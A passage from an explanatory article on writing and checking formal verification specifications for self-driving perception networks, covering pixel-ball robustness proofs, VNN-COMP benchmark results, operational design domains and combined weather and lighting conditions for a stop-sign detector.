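# Verification specifications for autonomous-vehicle perception: matching deployment conditions and avoiding excessive leniency

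## What is a verification specification for a perception system?

A verification specification for a perception system states precisely which inputs the system must handle and which outputs it may give for them. The perception system is the part of a self-driving vehicle that turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into estimates of objects, lanes and signs. Planning software relies on those estimates alone, so if the perception system misses a child at the kerb, the planner computes a path as if the child were not there.

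Most perception systems rely on neural networks. A neural network is a function f that uses a series of layers to turn one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another, such as scores for "car", "cyclist" and "stop sign". Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. A training program adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on a large collection of labelled examples.

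### The form of a specification

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the property that a verifier checks as an implication:

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

For every input x in the input set X, the output f(x) must lie in the allowed set Y, called the output property. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still use this form in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, calling X the input specification and Y the output specification.

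This example illustrates the two sets with made-up numbers. A shuttle carries passengers around one city district at up to 25 mph, by day and by night, in dry weather and in rain. Those limits form its operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions for which its makers designed the driving system. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes this definition from SAE J3016, the standard that defines driving automation terms, and adds that the conditions can include geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic. The shuttle's detector f takes one image from the front camera and returns a list of signs, each with a distance. Here are two specifications for it.

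- Weak: in clear daylight, with an unobstructed stop sign 10 to 20 metres ahead, the detector reports a traffic sign of some kind. In symbols, f(x) ∈ Y₁ for every x ∈ X₁. X₁ holds every image that the camera can record under those conditions, and Y₁ holds every output list with at least one sign on it.
- Stronger: by day or night, dry or raining, with an unobstructed stop sign 10 to 40 metres ahead, the detector reports a stop sign and places it within 2 metres of its true distance. In symbols, f(x) ∈ Y₂(x) for every x ∈ X₂. Here the allowed outputs depend on x, because the true distance differs from image to image.

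### Proof and testing

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification for every input in the set X. It returns one of three results. "Proven" means that every input in X produces an output in Y. A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. "Unknown" means that the program stopped without finding a proof or a counterexample.

Many verifiers can return "unknown" because, for speed, they compute a region that contains every output the network can give on X but may be larger than necessary. If the whole region lies inside Y, the property is proved. If part of it lies outside, either the network violates the property or the region is too loose. The branch-and-bound method that Ren and colleagues study then picks one ReLU, splits the problem into one case where its input is negative and one where it is not, and computes a tighter region for each.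 It keeps splitting until every branch passes, it finds a real violation, or time runs out. Liu and colleagues call a method sound if it returns "holds" only when the property holds, and complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. All the methods in their survey are sound, but many give up completeness for speed.

In the yearly contest for these tools, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply the input that causes it, since anyone can check that input by running the network on it.

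Testing checks only a sample of the images in a set, whereas a proof covers all of them. The shuttle's makers could run the detector on a thousand photographs of stop signs in clear daylight. One failure would refute the weak specification, but a thousand passes would not prove it, because X₁ contains far more than a thousand images. Even a thumbnail of 32 by 32 colour pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, allows about 10 to the power 7,398 different pictures.

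For this stronger guarantee, a verifier needs X written as a formula over pixel values or over something from which a program can compute them, whereas a tester needs only examples of X, which can be collected on the road. The proof also concerns a mathematical model of the network, not the deployed network itself. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that verifiers often treat networks as functions on real numbers, while the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. So "certified" in this field means that a verifier has proven a stated property of a stated model, not that a regulator has approved the system.

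### Why nobody can write down a pedestrian

For most software, the specification exists before the program. An engineer can define a sorted list and then check that a program sorts. With image classifiers, the network comes first. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, argues that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog, we probably would not need a network to classify animals. People train a network on examples because they lack such a definition, but a verifier needs one to check the network.

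Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, examined how far "pedestrian" can be specified. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing upright, is very probably a pedestrian, but this description misses somebody in a wheelchair or half hidden behind a parked van. An object at least eight feet tall is very probably not a pedestrian, but neither are most shorter objects. The first description also depends on "leg", "arm" and "head", which nobody can define in pixel values any more than they can define "pedestrian".

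A stop sign is also hard to specify formally, even though traffic rules fix the shape, colour and wording of the physical sign. Its pixels in an image depend on distance, angle, light, dirt and the camera, so X₁ and X₂ above are clear in English but have no formula yet.

This gap matters in practice because ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, assumes that developers specify each component completely and check each design step against that specification. Salay and Czarnecki weighted the standard's verification and testing methods by how strongly it recommends them. By this weighting, about half cannot be used without a specification, even if engineers can understand how the component works. They also rejected the training set as a substitute for a specification because it is finite, it may not represent conditions on the road, and the dangerous cases in it are often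 rare.

They suggest one workaround, which is to specify obstacle detection instead of pedestrian detection. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete specification, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can have one, because lidar or radar with ordinary signal processing can find obstacles without knowing what they are. The obstacle requirement is also stricter, since every pedestrian is an obstacle. This works for avoiding collisions, but not when the vehicle must treat a person differently from a bin or obey what is written on a stop sign.

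In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) accept that image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense, because the ideal is to match the labels people give. They instead start from one image and assume that every image in a region around it looks the same to a person and so must belong to the same class. The verifier can then check that the network's class does not change anywhere in the region. Research has largely followed this approach. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) still describes a field concentrated on a narrow class of properties, most notably this kind of local robustness. But the user chooses the region and the changes it allows, such as scratches, camera angles or lighting, and the result depends on that choice. The definition also compares the network's answers only with its own answer on the starting image, so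 a network that labels a stop sign "speed limit" throughout the region meets it.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, ran into the same difficulty with a network from Audi that computes the next waypoint and the vehicle's orientation from camera images. They wanted to show that when the road bends strongly to the right, the network's output never steers strongly to the left. The output half of this specification needs only a few inequalities on the steering values. For the input half, they considered it practically impossible to express "road strongly bends to the right" as constraints on pixels. So they had people label images by whether they showed such a bend, and used the labels to train a small second network that takes the values at a late layer of the first as its input. The verifier could then check whether any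 values at that layer cause the small network to detect a strong right bend while the first network's output steers strongly left.

With this set-up they proved, under certain conditions, that the network cannot suggest steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove the more demanding property that it never suggests going straight on there, and suspected that the network itself was the reason. For some other conditions, such as vehicles in the adjacent lane, the small network did little better than chance. Whenever it fails to recognise a real right-hand bend, that image is unintentionally left out of the input set, and the proof no longer covers it.

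### When one specification is more lenient than another

One specification is more lenient than another if every system that meets the second also meets the first, but not vice versa. We can make a specification more lenient by shrinking X, so that the system has fewer inputs to handle, or by enlarging Y, so that more outputs count as acceptable. The weak stop-sign specification does both. Every image in X₁ is also in X₂, and any output that names a stop sign at the right distance also contains a sign of some kind, so a detector that meets the stronger specification also meets the weak one.

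This is only a partial order. For example, a specification that covers night but accepts any sign is not comparable to one that covers only daylight but requires the right distance, because each accepts some detector that the other rejects.

A perception system's specification can be lenient in the conditions it covers, the errors it forbids, the failure rate it allows and the assumptions it makes about the rest of the vehicle.

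X₁ contains no night or rain, so a detector that stops working at sunset still meets the weak specification. Range is just as important as lighting and weather, and easier to overlook. At 25 mph, the shuttle covers about 11 metres a second. With half a second of delay and moderate braking at 3 metres per second squared, it needs roughly 26 metres to stop. A detector that first reports the sign at 20 metres still meets the weak specification, but the shuttle must then brake much harder or overrun the line.

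Y₁ accepts "speed limit" where the sign means stop. Y₂ rules that out, but it still allows a detector that reports eight stop signs in every image, at 12, 16, 20 metres and so on up to 40. One of these reports is always within 2 metres of the true distance, so the detector meets Y₂, even though it would make the shuttle brake on every street. Neither specification includes images without a stop sign, so neither forbids false detections.

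A similar gap opens when a rule refers to what the network reports rather than what is on the road. *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in temporal logic that ties stopping to a stop sign identified with a probability of at least 0.9, with a limit of 0.3 seconds. A detector that never identifies a stop sign satisfies this rule everywhere. The paper's rule for pedestrians avoids this problem because it starts from the pedestrians actually present. For each one within a given range, the detector must report a pedestrian at almost the same position.

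"For every x in X" tolerates no failures, and few perception networks could meet that standard on real roads. A specification can instead allow f(x) to fall outside Y on a share p of the images, and a larger p is more lenient. Because p is an average over all the images, it can hide failures concentrated in one condition. If one in a hundred of the shuttle's encounters with stop signs happens on a rainy night, and p is one in a hundred, the detector may miss every one of those signs and still pass. Bensalem and colleagues have a version for video that lets the detector miss an object at most once in a stated number of frames. If that number is two, the detector may miss a pedestrian in every second frame.

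Assumptions about the rest of the vehicle are the hardest to see because they are often not written in any formula. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described running several detection algorithms in parallel on different sensors. The engineer reasoned that they were very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian, so each component could have a reasonable requirement. This is sensible as long as the misses are independent. If three components each miss one pedestrian in a hundred independently, all three will miss the same pedestrian in one case in a million. If low sun blinds all three together, that could rise to one in a hundred. The shuttle's specifications also assume that the shuttle is inside its ODD when it meets the sign. Guidance from the University of York treats this as something to demonstrate, and requires the vehicle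 to detect when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state.

### When leniency makes a specification useless

A specification is too lenient to be useful when some system that meets it is unsafe in the vehicle's ODD. If the shuttle ran only by day, leaving out night would do no harm. But the shuttle also drives at night, so the weak stop-sign specification is too lenient, because the detector that stops seeing signs at sunset meets it. The stronger specification is also too lenient, because the detector that reports eight phantom signs meets it. Adding images without stop signs, and forbidding the detector to report one in them, would fix that particular problem.

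Taken literally, the criterion is very strict, since no requirement on sign detection can rule out a shuttle with bad brakes. It makes sense only if the rest of the vehicle behaves as the specification assumes, and if we judge all the specifications in a safety case together. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A narrow property can still help engineers find faults, but it cannot by itself show that the vehicle is safe.

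Safety is also a property of the vehicle rather than the network, so the criterion has to start from the vehicle. *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021) does this for automatic emergency braking. Its top-level property is that the distance between the car and any object always stays above a minimum, with no reference to the network's inputs or outputs. Analysing the network against this property revealed one misclassified image that was of no concern and another that was a real hazard, though both would count equally as network errors. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) similarly starts from the crash risk in each driving situation within the ODD and derives the range at which the system must detect a pedestrian and the limits on its uncertainty and delay.

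### Strict but irrelevant

The opposite fault is an input set full of images that no camera could produce. Adding them makes a specification stricter, because the system must handle more inputs correctly, but not more relevant to driving. Cheng and colleagues report that when X contains every possible combination of pixel values, the verifier always finds counterexamples, but experts reject them because they are too far from anything seen in practice, such as images without texture. A shuttle maker who got this result would not learn whether its detector recognizes stop signs, and might discard a good detector.

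To fix this, they recorded the range of values that the training images produce at a late layer of the network, and let the verifier consider only values within that range. The proof then holds only if every image on the road also stays within the range, so a monitor has to check this while the vehicle drives and raise a warning when an image falls outside. Without the monitor, a set drawn from training data could easily be too small. A badly chosen set can also include unrealistic inputs while missing real ones. For example, the set of all tiny pixel changes to a hundred daylight photographs of stop signs includes many noise patterns that no lens would produce, but no pictures taken at night.

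## What does a proof about small pixel changes establish?

Most proofs about image networks concern a pixel ball: the set of all images in which no pixel value differs from a given image by more than a fixed amount. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, write it as:

B(x, ε) = {x′ : ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε}

Here x is the starting image and ε is the radius. The expression with double bars is the largest difference in any single pixel value, a distance that mathematicians call L-infinity. All the pixels may change at once, each in its own direction, as long as none changes by more than ε. A network is robust on the ball if it gives every image in it the same class i as the starting image:

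f(x′)ᵢ − f(x′)ⱼ > 0 for every x′ in B(x, ε) and every other class j

This fits the general form x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y, where X is the ball and Y is the set of outputs in which class i has the highest score. Cameras usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many networks rescale these numbers to between 0 and 1. On that scale, a radius of 1/255 allows every value to move up or down by one level, which nobody would notice in a photograph.

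### Bound propagation by hand

A verifier cannot run the network on every image in a ball because there are too many. For a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, the ball contains about 10 to the power 3,870 images even if each colour value can change by at most one level. Bound propagation instead computes, layer by layer, a range for each neuron that contains every value it can take on those images.

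Two pixels and two ReLU neurons are enough to show how. Both pixels start at 0.5, and the radius is 0.1, or about 25 levels out of 255, so each pixel can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The network is:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.75

The output y is the score for "stop sign" minus the score for "speed limit", so the network classifies the image as a stop sign when y is positive. On the starting image, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and y is 0.25. We want to prove that y stays positive on the whole ball.

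The simplest method tracks only the lowest and highest values at each step. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and ReLU turns negative values into zero, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. The lower bound on y combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, giving 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.75 = −0.15. The upper bound is 1.2 − 0 − 0.75 = 0.45. Since the range includes negative numbers, the method returns "unknown".

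On this ball, y never falls below 0.05. The computed range is too wide because it combines h₁ = 0.8, which requires both pixels to be 0.4, with h₂ = 0.2, which requires x₁ to be 0.6, and no image can satisfy both requirements. The range still contains the output for every image in the ball, because each step keeps every value it can produce.

A better method keeps formulas in terms of the pixels instead of plain ranges. For any z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line 0.5z + 0.1. Putting this line in place of h₂ gives

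y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 − 0.75 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.85

which is smallest when both pixels are 0.4, where it equals −0.05. That is closer to the truth but still below zero. The verifier now splits the problem at the second ReLU. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂ − 0.75, which is at least 0.05. If x₁ is smaller, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.75, which is also at least 0.05. Both cases pass, and the property is proven.

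Each method certifies a different radius for the same network. Plain ranges prove the property for radii below 0.0625, the straight line for radii below about 0.083, and splitting for any radius below 0.125. Above 0.125 the property is false. For example, at a radius of 0.13 the ball contains the image with both pixels at 0.37, where y is −0.01 and the network outputs a speed limit.

Competition tools automate these steps for networks with thousands or millions of neurons. α,β-CROWN, which won in 2025 and 2026, uses straight-line bounds, adjusts their slopes to tighten the result, and splits the remaining cases. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this combination, run on graphics processors. The computation needed for splitting grows quickly because every undecided ReLU can double the number of cases.

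The method guarantees that a range is never too narrow, but a program implementing it can still contain errors. The α,β-CROWN team built a benchmark, SoundnessBench, in which every instance has a hidden counterexample, so any reported proof is wrong. Of its 50 instances in 2025, NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 as proven, and CORA, a tool from Munich, reported 18.

Rounding can also change the result, and in 2025 some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a tiny margin. In principle, one tool could have proved a property while another refuted it, and the organisers would have had to accept both answers. Since 2026, the input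 of a counterexample must lie exactly inside the input set.

### The driving benchmarks

VNN-COMP tests all tools on the same networks and properties, with the same time limits, on machines of equal cost. A benchmark is a group of related instances, each with one network, one property and one time limit. Three of the 25 benchmarks in 2025 (traffic signs, YOLO and CCTSDB) involve detecting or recognizing objects that matter for driving. The MetaRoom benchmark is for indoor robots, but is a useful comparison because its input sets come from camera movement. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on these four benchmarks, as reported by Kaulen and colleagues.

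| Benchmark | Task | Instances | Proven | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | name the sign in an image | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| YOLO | detect objects | 72 | 61 | 0 | 11 |
| CCTSDB | detect road signs | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| MetaRoom | name an indoor object | 100 | 94 | 5 | 1 |

Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timisoara proposed the traffic-sign benchmark. It has three binarized networks, which store weights, activations or both as −1 or +1 to save memory and energy. The networks sort images of 64, 48 and 30 pixels a side into 43 classes of German road sign, with accuracies of about 96%, 95% and 82%, respectively. For each network, Eraşcu and Postovan picked three test images at random and put balls of radius 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 around each, giving 45 instances. They do not state the unit, but the radii are presumably levels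 out of 255.

α,β-CROWN was the only tool with a result on this benchmark in 2025, and it did not prove a single instance. Since only two instances remained unsolved, at least seven of the nine smallest balls contain an image that the network gets wrong. Binarization probably contributes to this. When a network keeps only the sign of a value, a tiny change that moves the value across zero flips it from −1 to +1. The tools also had difficulty with these networks in 2023. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) reports that four of that year's seven tools handled between 6 and 36 of the 45 instances, with one to four wrong results or missing counterexamples.

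The α,β-CROWN team built the YOLO benchmark from YOLOv2, a detector that finds and classifies the objects in an image in a single pass. To make verification easier, the team replaced the detector's main part with a much smaller network that takes 52-by-52-pixel images. If such an image covered a 60-degree view of the road, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide would be less than one pixel wide at 40 metres and about three pixels wide at 10 metres.

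The network outputs five boxes for each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, 845 in all, each with a position, a confidence score and a class. The property holds if, for every allowed change to the image, at least one box still reports the original object with enough confidence. It doesn't restrict the other boxes, so a detector that reports many nonexistent objects on the road can still pass. The team also trained the network on images altered to fool it, which makes this kind of property easier to meet.

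Four tools each proved between 40 and 71 of the 72 YOLO instances, and none found a counterexample. NNV proved 71, but one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the results do not show which method it used here. On another image benchmark, CIFAR-100, the organisers counted 19 of NNV's 190 claimed proofs as wrong when they allowed a small rounding tolerance in the counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's 61 proofs are therefore the safer figure for YOLO.

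CCTSDB is harder to interpret because Kaulen and colleagues had not received a description of it. They list a network of about 100,000 parameters and an effective input dimension of 2, so only two numbers vary within an instance. These could set the position of a mark on the image or the strength of two effects, but the report does not define them. The low dimension makes verification easier, because a verifier can cut a two-dimensional set into small squares and check each one. The verifiers PyRAT and α,β-CROWN both solved all 39 instances.

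The benchmark shares its name with a far more varied dataset of Chinese road signs. *Squeeze-Aware-YOLO* (2026) reports that the dataset contains 18,356 traffic scenes with mandatory, prohibitory and warning signs, and *YOLO-CCA* (2024) reports that the scenes include rain, fog, cloud, snow and night. A proof in which two numbers vary around a chosen image cannot cover that range of scenes, even if the detector was trained on all of them.

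The MetaRoom benchmark records the lowest and highest value each pixel takes as the camera moves or turns slightly. These ranges come from physical movements, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. At 25 mph, the shuttle from the earlier example travels a hundredth of a millimetre in less than a microsecond.

In another driving-themed benchmark, a generator network draws a picture of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the estimate must stay within a range slightly wider than the range of distances given to the generator. Three tools solved all 21 instances, with 9 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Distance matters for braking, so this property is more relevant to driving than one about class labels. But each proof covers only pictures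 that the generator can draw, not images from a camera.

### What the contest chose for convenience

The contest exists to compare tools, and several of its rules make sense for that purpose but not for choosing a safety specification.

The teams that enter tools also vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark goes into the regular track, which produces the overall score, if at least half of the teams vote for it. In 2025, the traffic signs, YOLO and CCTSDB benchmarks all went into the extended track. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list traffic signs and YOLO in the regular track in one table of their report and in the extended track in another. The three benchmarks kept the same number of instances, 156 of the 3,618 total, or about 4%.

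Designers also select instances by difficulty. For a benchmark with vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the α,β-CROWN team removed images for which a standard attack found a counterexample and images that a basic verifier could easily prove. Their tool then proved 125 of the remaining 200 instances. Because of this selection, the 62.5% success rate is not the share of all images on which the networks are robust. For CIFAR-100, the same team removed instances that were easy to prove but kept some with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to catch tools that make false claims.

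Time is also a constraint. The 2025 and 2026 rules cap the sum of the time limits in each benchmark at six hours, although the 2026 report lists two benchmarks that exceed the cap. Six hours allows eight minutes for each of the 45 traffic-sign instances. A designer who wants tools to finish in time will choose a small network, as with YOLO. The vision transformers are also deliberately shallow and narrow, and they classify only about 60% of their test images correctly, so a proof about them concerns networks too inaccurate to use in a car.

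Verification can still succeed on large networks. One benchmark uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances, 17 with a proof. Some instances allow changes to a single pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. So the difficulty depends on how many values can change, and by how much, as well as on the size of the network.

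The organisers look for benchmarks that have become too easy. In 2026 Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that first searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting. If it solves nearly every instance of a benchmark, that benchmark no longer separates good tools from weak ones. But this only tests whether a benchmark is hard for verifiers, not whether it is relevant to driving.

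### One level against a change in the light

Suppose the sun comes out and every colour value in the shuttle's image rises by 10% of the full scale, or about 25 levels out of 255. The new image lies far outside a ball of radius 1/255, which includes brightness changes of at most one level.

We could enlarge the ball to 25/255 to cover larger brightness changes, but it would then include many other images too. Shifting all values together by up to 25 levels in either direction produces 51 images. A pixel ball lets each value change independently, which gives about 10 to the power 13,852 images for a 52 by 52 colour image. Almost all of these are the original image with noise over it. If the network fails on even one of them, the ball can't be verified, even if the network handles all 51 brightness levels correctly.

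A small radius excludes ordinary changes in lighting, while a large one includes so many artificial images that the property is often false. An input set in which only the brightness varies avoids this problem, and engineers can define similar sets for fog and night. Even a uniform 10% brightness shift is mild compared with low sun, headlights or the exit from a tunnel, where part of the image may turn almost white while the rest stays dark.

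### The case for pixel balls

Pixel balls are well suited to comparing verifiers. Two inequalities per pixel value define each one, the same definition works for any image network, and the organisers can check a claimed counterexample by running the network once. These checks have exposed false proofs from several tools in the contest, and they work whether or not the inputs resemble a road. But a tool's score does not measure how safe the networks are.

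Another argument is that a network should at least be stable close to an image it has seen. Because of sensor noise, a camera rarely records exactly the same values twice, even when the scene is still. A sign classifier whose answer can flip after a one-level change should therefore be examined further, and the traffic-sign results are a good reason to distrust those three networks.

A counterexample shows that a harmful pattern exists, not how often a camera will produce it. A search program adjusts thousands of pixel values together until the answer changes, and random noise is much less likely to hit such a combination. Engineers can measure how often camera noise causes errors by adding noise recorded from the real camera and counting them. A proof rules out every harmful pattern up to a chosen size around one image, but it doesn't cover the next image.

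A proof over a pixel ball also covers the worst case in the ball, however unlikely it is. This would matter if an attacker could alter the image data inside the vehicle, but only by a level or two per pixel. An attacker with that access seems to have little reason to keep the changes so small. An attacker without it has to change the scene itself, for example with a sticker, which alters a few pixels by a large amount and so falls outside a small ball.

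### Unseen images fall outside the balls

Together, proofs about individual images could still be useful on the road if the balls around enough training images covered most of what the vehicle will see. Geng and colleagues tested this idea on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and found that balls around the training images covered 0% of the test images.

To see why, they measured the distance between all pairs of images of the same digit. For every digit, even the closest pair was clearly further apart than 0.05, the largest radius used in the 2021 competition. One test image of a "1" is 0.53 away from its nearest training image, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network classifies an altered version of that training image, only 0.2 away from it, as an 8. A ball around the training image large enough to reach the test image would also contain the altered version, so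 the property would be false there and even a faster verifier could not prove it.

These distances are large because L-infinity depends only on the pixel that changes most. If a pen stroke moves sideways by one pixel, some pixels go from black to white and the distance is close to 1, although the digit looks the same. Geng and colleagues did not study road images, but small movements should produce large distances there too. At 25 mph and 30 frames a second, the shuttle moves about 37 centimetres between frames, so the edges of a stop sign shift in the image and pixels along them change from red to whatever is behind the sign. The next frame is probably outside any ball around the current one that a verifier could certify.

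The two traffic-sign networks that take 64×64 and 48×48 pixel images score about 96% and 95% on German signs, but only 82% to 88% on the matching classes of Belgian and Chinese signs. A shuttle that never leaves Germany does not have to read Belgian or Chinese signs, but checking small pixel changes to a German photograph could not reveal this drop of 7 to 15 percentage points.

Competition radii have not grown to close this gap. The 2025 vision-transformer benchmark used colour photographs and a radius of 1/255, less than a tenth of the 0.05 used in the 2021 digit benchmark. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it gives no sign that the balls now reach unseen images.

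Geng and colleagues propose a different kind of input set, defined by which neurons in the network are active. A ReLU neuron is active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero. For each digit, they run the training images through the network and list the neurons that are active for at least 99% of them and those that are inactive for at least 99%. The input set contains every input that matches this list, called a neural activation pattern. Neurons not on the list can be in either state.

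With this set, a verifier called Marabou proved that every input matching the pattern for "1" receives the label 1, with no limit on pixel changes. The pattern matches 959 of the 1,135 test images of a "1" (84%), the highest share for any digit. The pattern for "8" matches only 71% of its test images. Geng and colleagues also proved that no input can match the patterns of two different digits.

The result depends heavily on the 99% threshold. At 100%, the list keeps only neurons that behave the same way for every training image of the digit, so more inputs match the pattern. The pattern for "1" covers 99% of the test images, but the proof fails because the pattern also includes inputs that the network misclassifies. At 90%, the list is longer and the pattern covers only 11% of the test images.

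For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Geng and colleagues had to combine patterns with balls of radius 0.12, ten times the radius in the 2021 benchmark, and lower the threshold to 90%. They verified three of seven images, ruling out only one wrong class for each.

For a vehicle, such a pattern has a serious drawback because it depends on the network it is supposed to check. If a stop sign at dusk activates different neurons from a stop sign at noon, the dusk image falls outside the input set, and the proof remains valid without covering it. The small network that Cheng and colleagues trained to recognise right-hand bends had the same weakness. Engineers would also have to extract new patterns after every retraining, so they could not write the specification before they had the network. They could use a pattern as a monitor that flags images that do not match, but even for the digit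 with the best coverage, it would flag about one image in six.

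## Which driving conditions must the specification include, and how severe?

Balls around recorded images leave out most of what a camera records on the road, so engineers need another way to choose the input set. They can start from the operational design domain and work out which physical conditions it includes, which of those can harm perception, and how severe each can get.

### From the operating domain to a list

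ISO (2023) published a common vocabulary for this first step as ISO 34503, a standard for describing an ODD. It sorts operating conditions into three groups:

- Scenery elements do not move. They include zones, junctions, temporary structures, and the lanes, signs, edges and surface of the drivable area.
- Environmental conditions include air temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall, particulates such as fog or dust, illumination and radio connectivity.
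- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

The shuttle's description (25 mph, day and night, dry and raining) covers only a few of these. It doesn't specify whether the shuttle may encounter roads still wet after rain, fog, a low sun behind a stop sign, or temporary signs at roadworks. Any condition missing from the description may also be missing from the input set.

ISO also separates the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions in the place where the vehicle will work. ISO describes the target domain as often a superset of the ODD, but a few lines later in the standard expects the ODD to include everything in the target domain. A target domain larger than the ODD is the more worrying case for the shuttle. Fog will occur in the district even if the ODD omits it, and a proof that covers only the ODD would then establish nothing about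 foggy mornings.

For such cases, ISO calls for an objective boundary between the two domains and a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle leaves its ODD. It considers tests outside the ODD important and requires developers to check how much of the ODD their test scenarios cover. ISO 34503 does not cover how to test each attribute or monitor it while the vehicle is driving.

### How seeing can fail

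Rain alone can darken the scene, streak the air, make the road reflective and leave drops on the lens, so engineers cannot tell from a list of weather and road features what will happen to an image. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021), the safety specification *ISO/PAS 21448* requires developers to identify such triggers, including poor weather and poor reflections. A hazard checklist makes that search more systematic.

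*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses a checklist called CV-HAZOP, which applies the "hazard and operability study", a method first developed for chemical plants, to computer vision. CV-HAZOP divides seeing into light sources, the medium the light travels through, the object, the observer (here the camera) and the algorithm. Each entry names one of these parts, a property of it that can change, and a guide word, such as "more" or "less", for how it changes. Entry 1018, for example, concerns a change in the camera's focus, which blurs the image.

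For the shuttle's stop sign, the first four places give a list like this:

- Light: the sun is low behind the sign, a street lamp has failed, or headlights dazzle the camera.
- Medium: fog, rain or spray lies between the camera and the sign.
- Object: the sign is faded, dirty or tilted, or someone is standing in front of it.
- Observer: the lens has drops or mud on it, or is out of focus.

Hu and colleagues kept only the 954 of the checklist's 1,470 entries that a change to a single image can represent. They removed entries about the algorithm, the number of observers and time. That suited their study, but a specification for a moving vehicle with several cameras needs many of the removed entries. For example, the system can classify the same sign differently in images from two cameras, or a frame can arrive late.

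Available software narrowed the list much further. The two image-processing collections used contain 50 transformations, of which 45 match an entry in the checklist and 31 can vary continuously in strength. Choosing one transformation per checklist entry left eight: contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise, and changes to the red, green and blue values. None of them shows rain, fog or a low sun, so an engineer who adopted this list unchanged would have a specification that omits those conditions.

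### Why conditions must be combined

Conditions also occur together, and testing them one at a time can miss failures. Suppose the shuttle's makers choose four kinds of light (daylight, low sun, dusk, night), four distances to the sign (10, 20, 30 and 40 metres), three levels of rain, three states of the lens (clean, drops, mud) and three levels of occlusion (nothing, a pole, a person). That gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 432 combinations. If they start from a clear day and change one factor at a time, they need only 13 settings, but they never test rain at night.

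A common compromise is to choose settings so that every pair of values appears in at least one of them. Here 16 well-chosen settings cover all 115 pairs, but they cannot cover every group of three. Light, rain and lens state alone have 36 combinations, so at least 20 are missing, and heavy rain at night with mud on the lens could be one of them.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of every combination in a similar grid. The team, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. They used three values each for cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's height and compass direction, and combined these with four levels of occlusion, for 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather and more obstructions, such as trees,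 bushes and altered signs.

Five object detectors, all trained on everyday photographs, looked for the sign. The researchers averaged the detectors' confidence, after setting any value below 0.20 to zero, and required the average to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance. They calculated that distance in metres as

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

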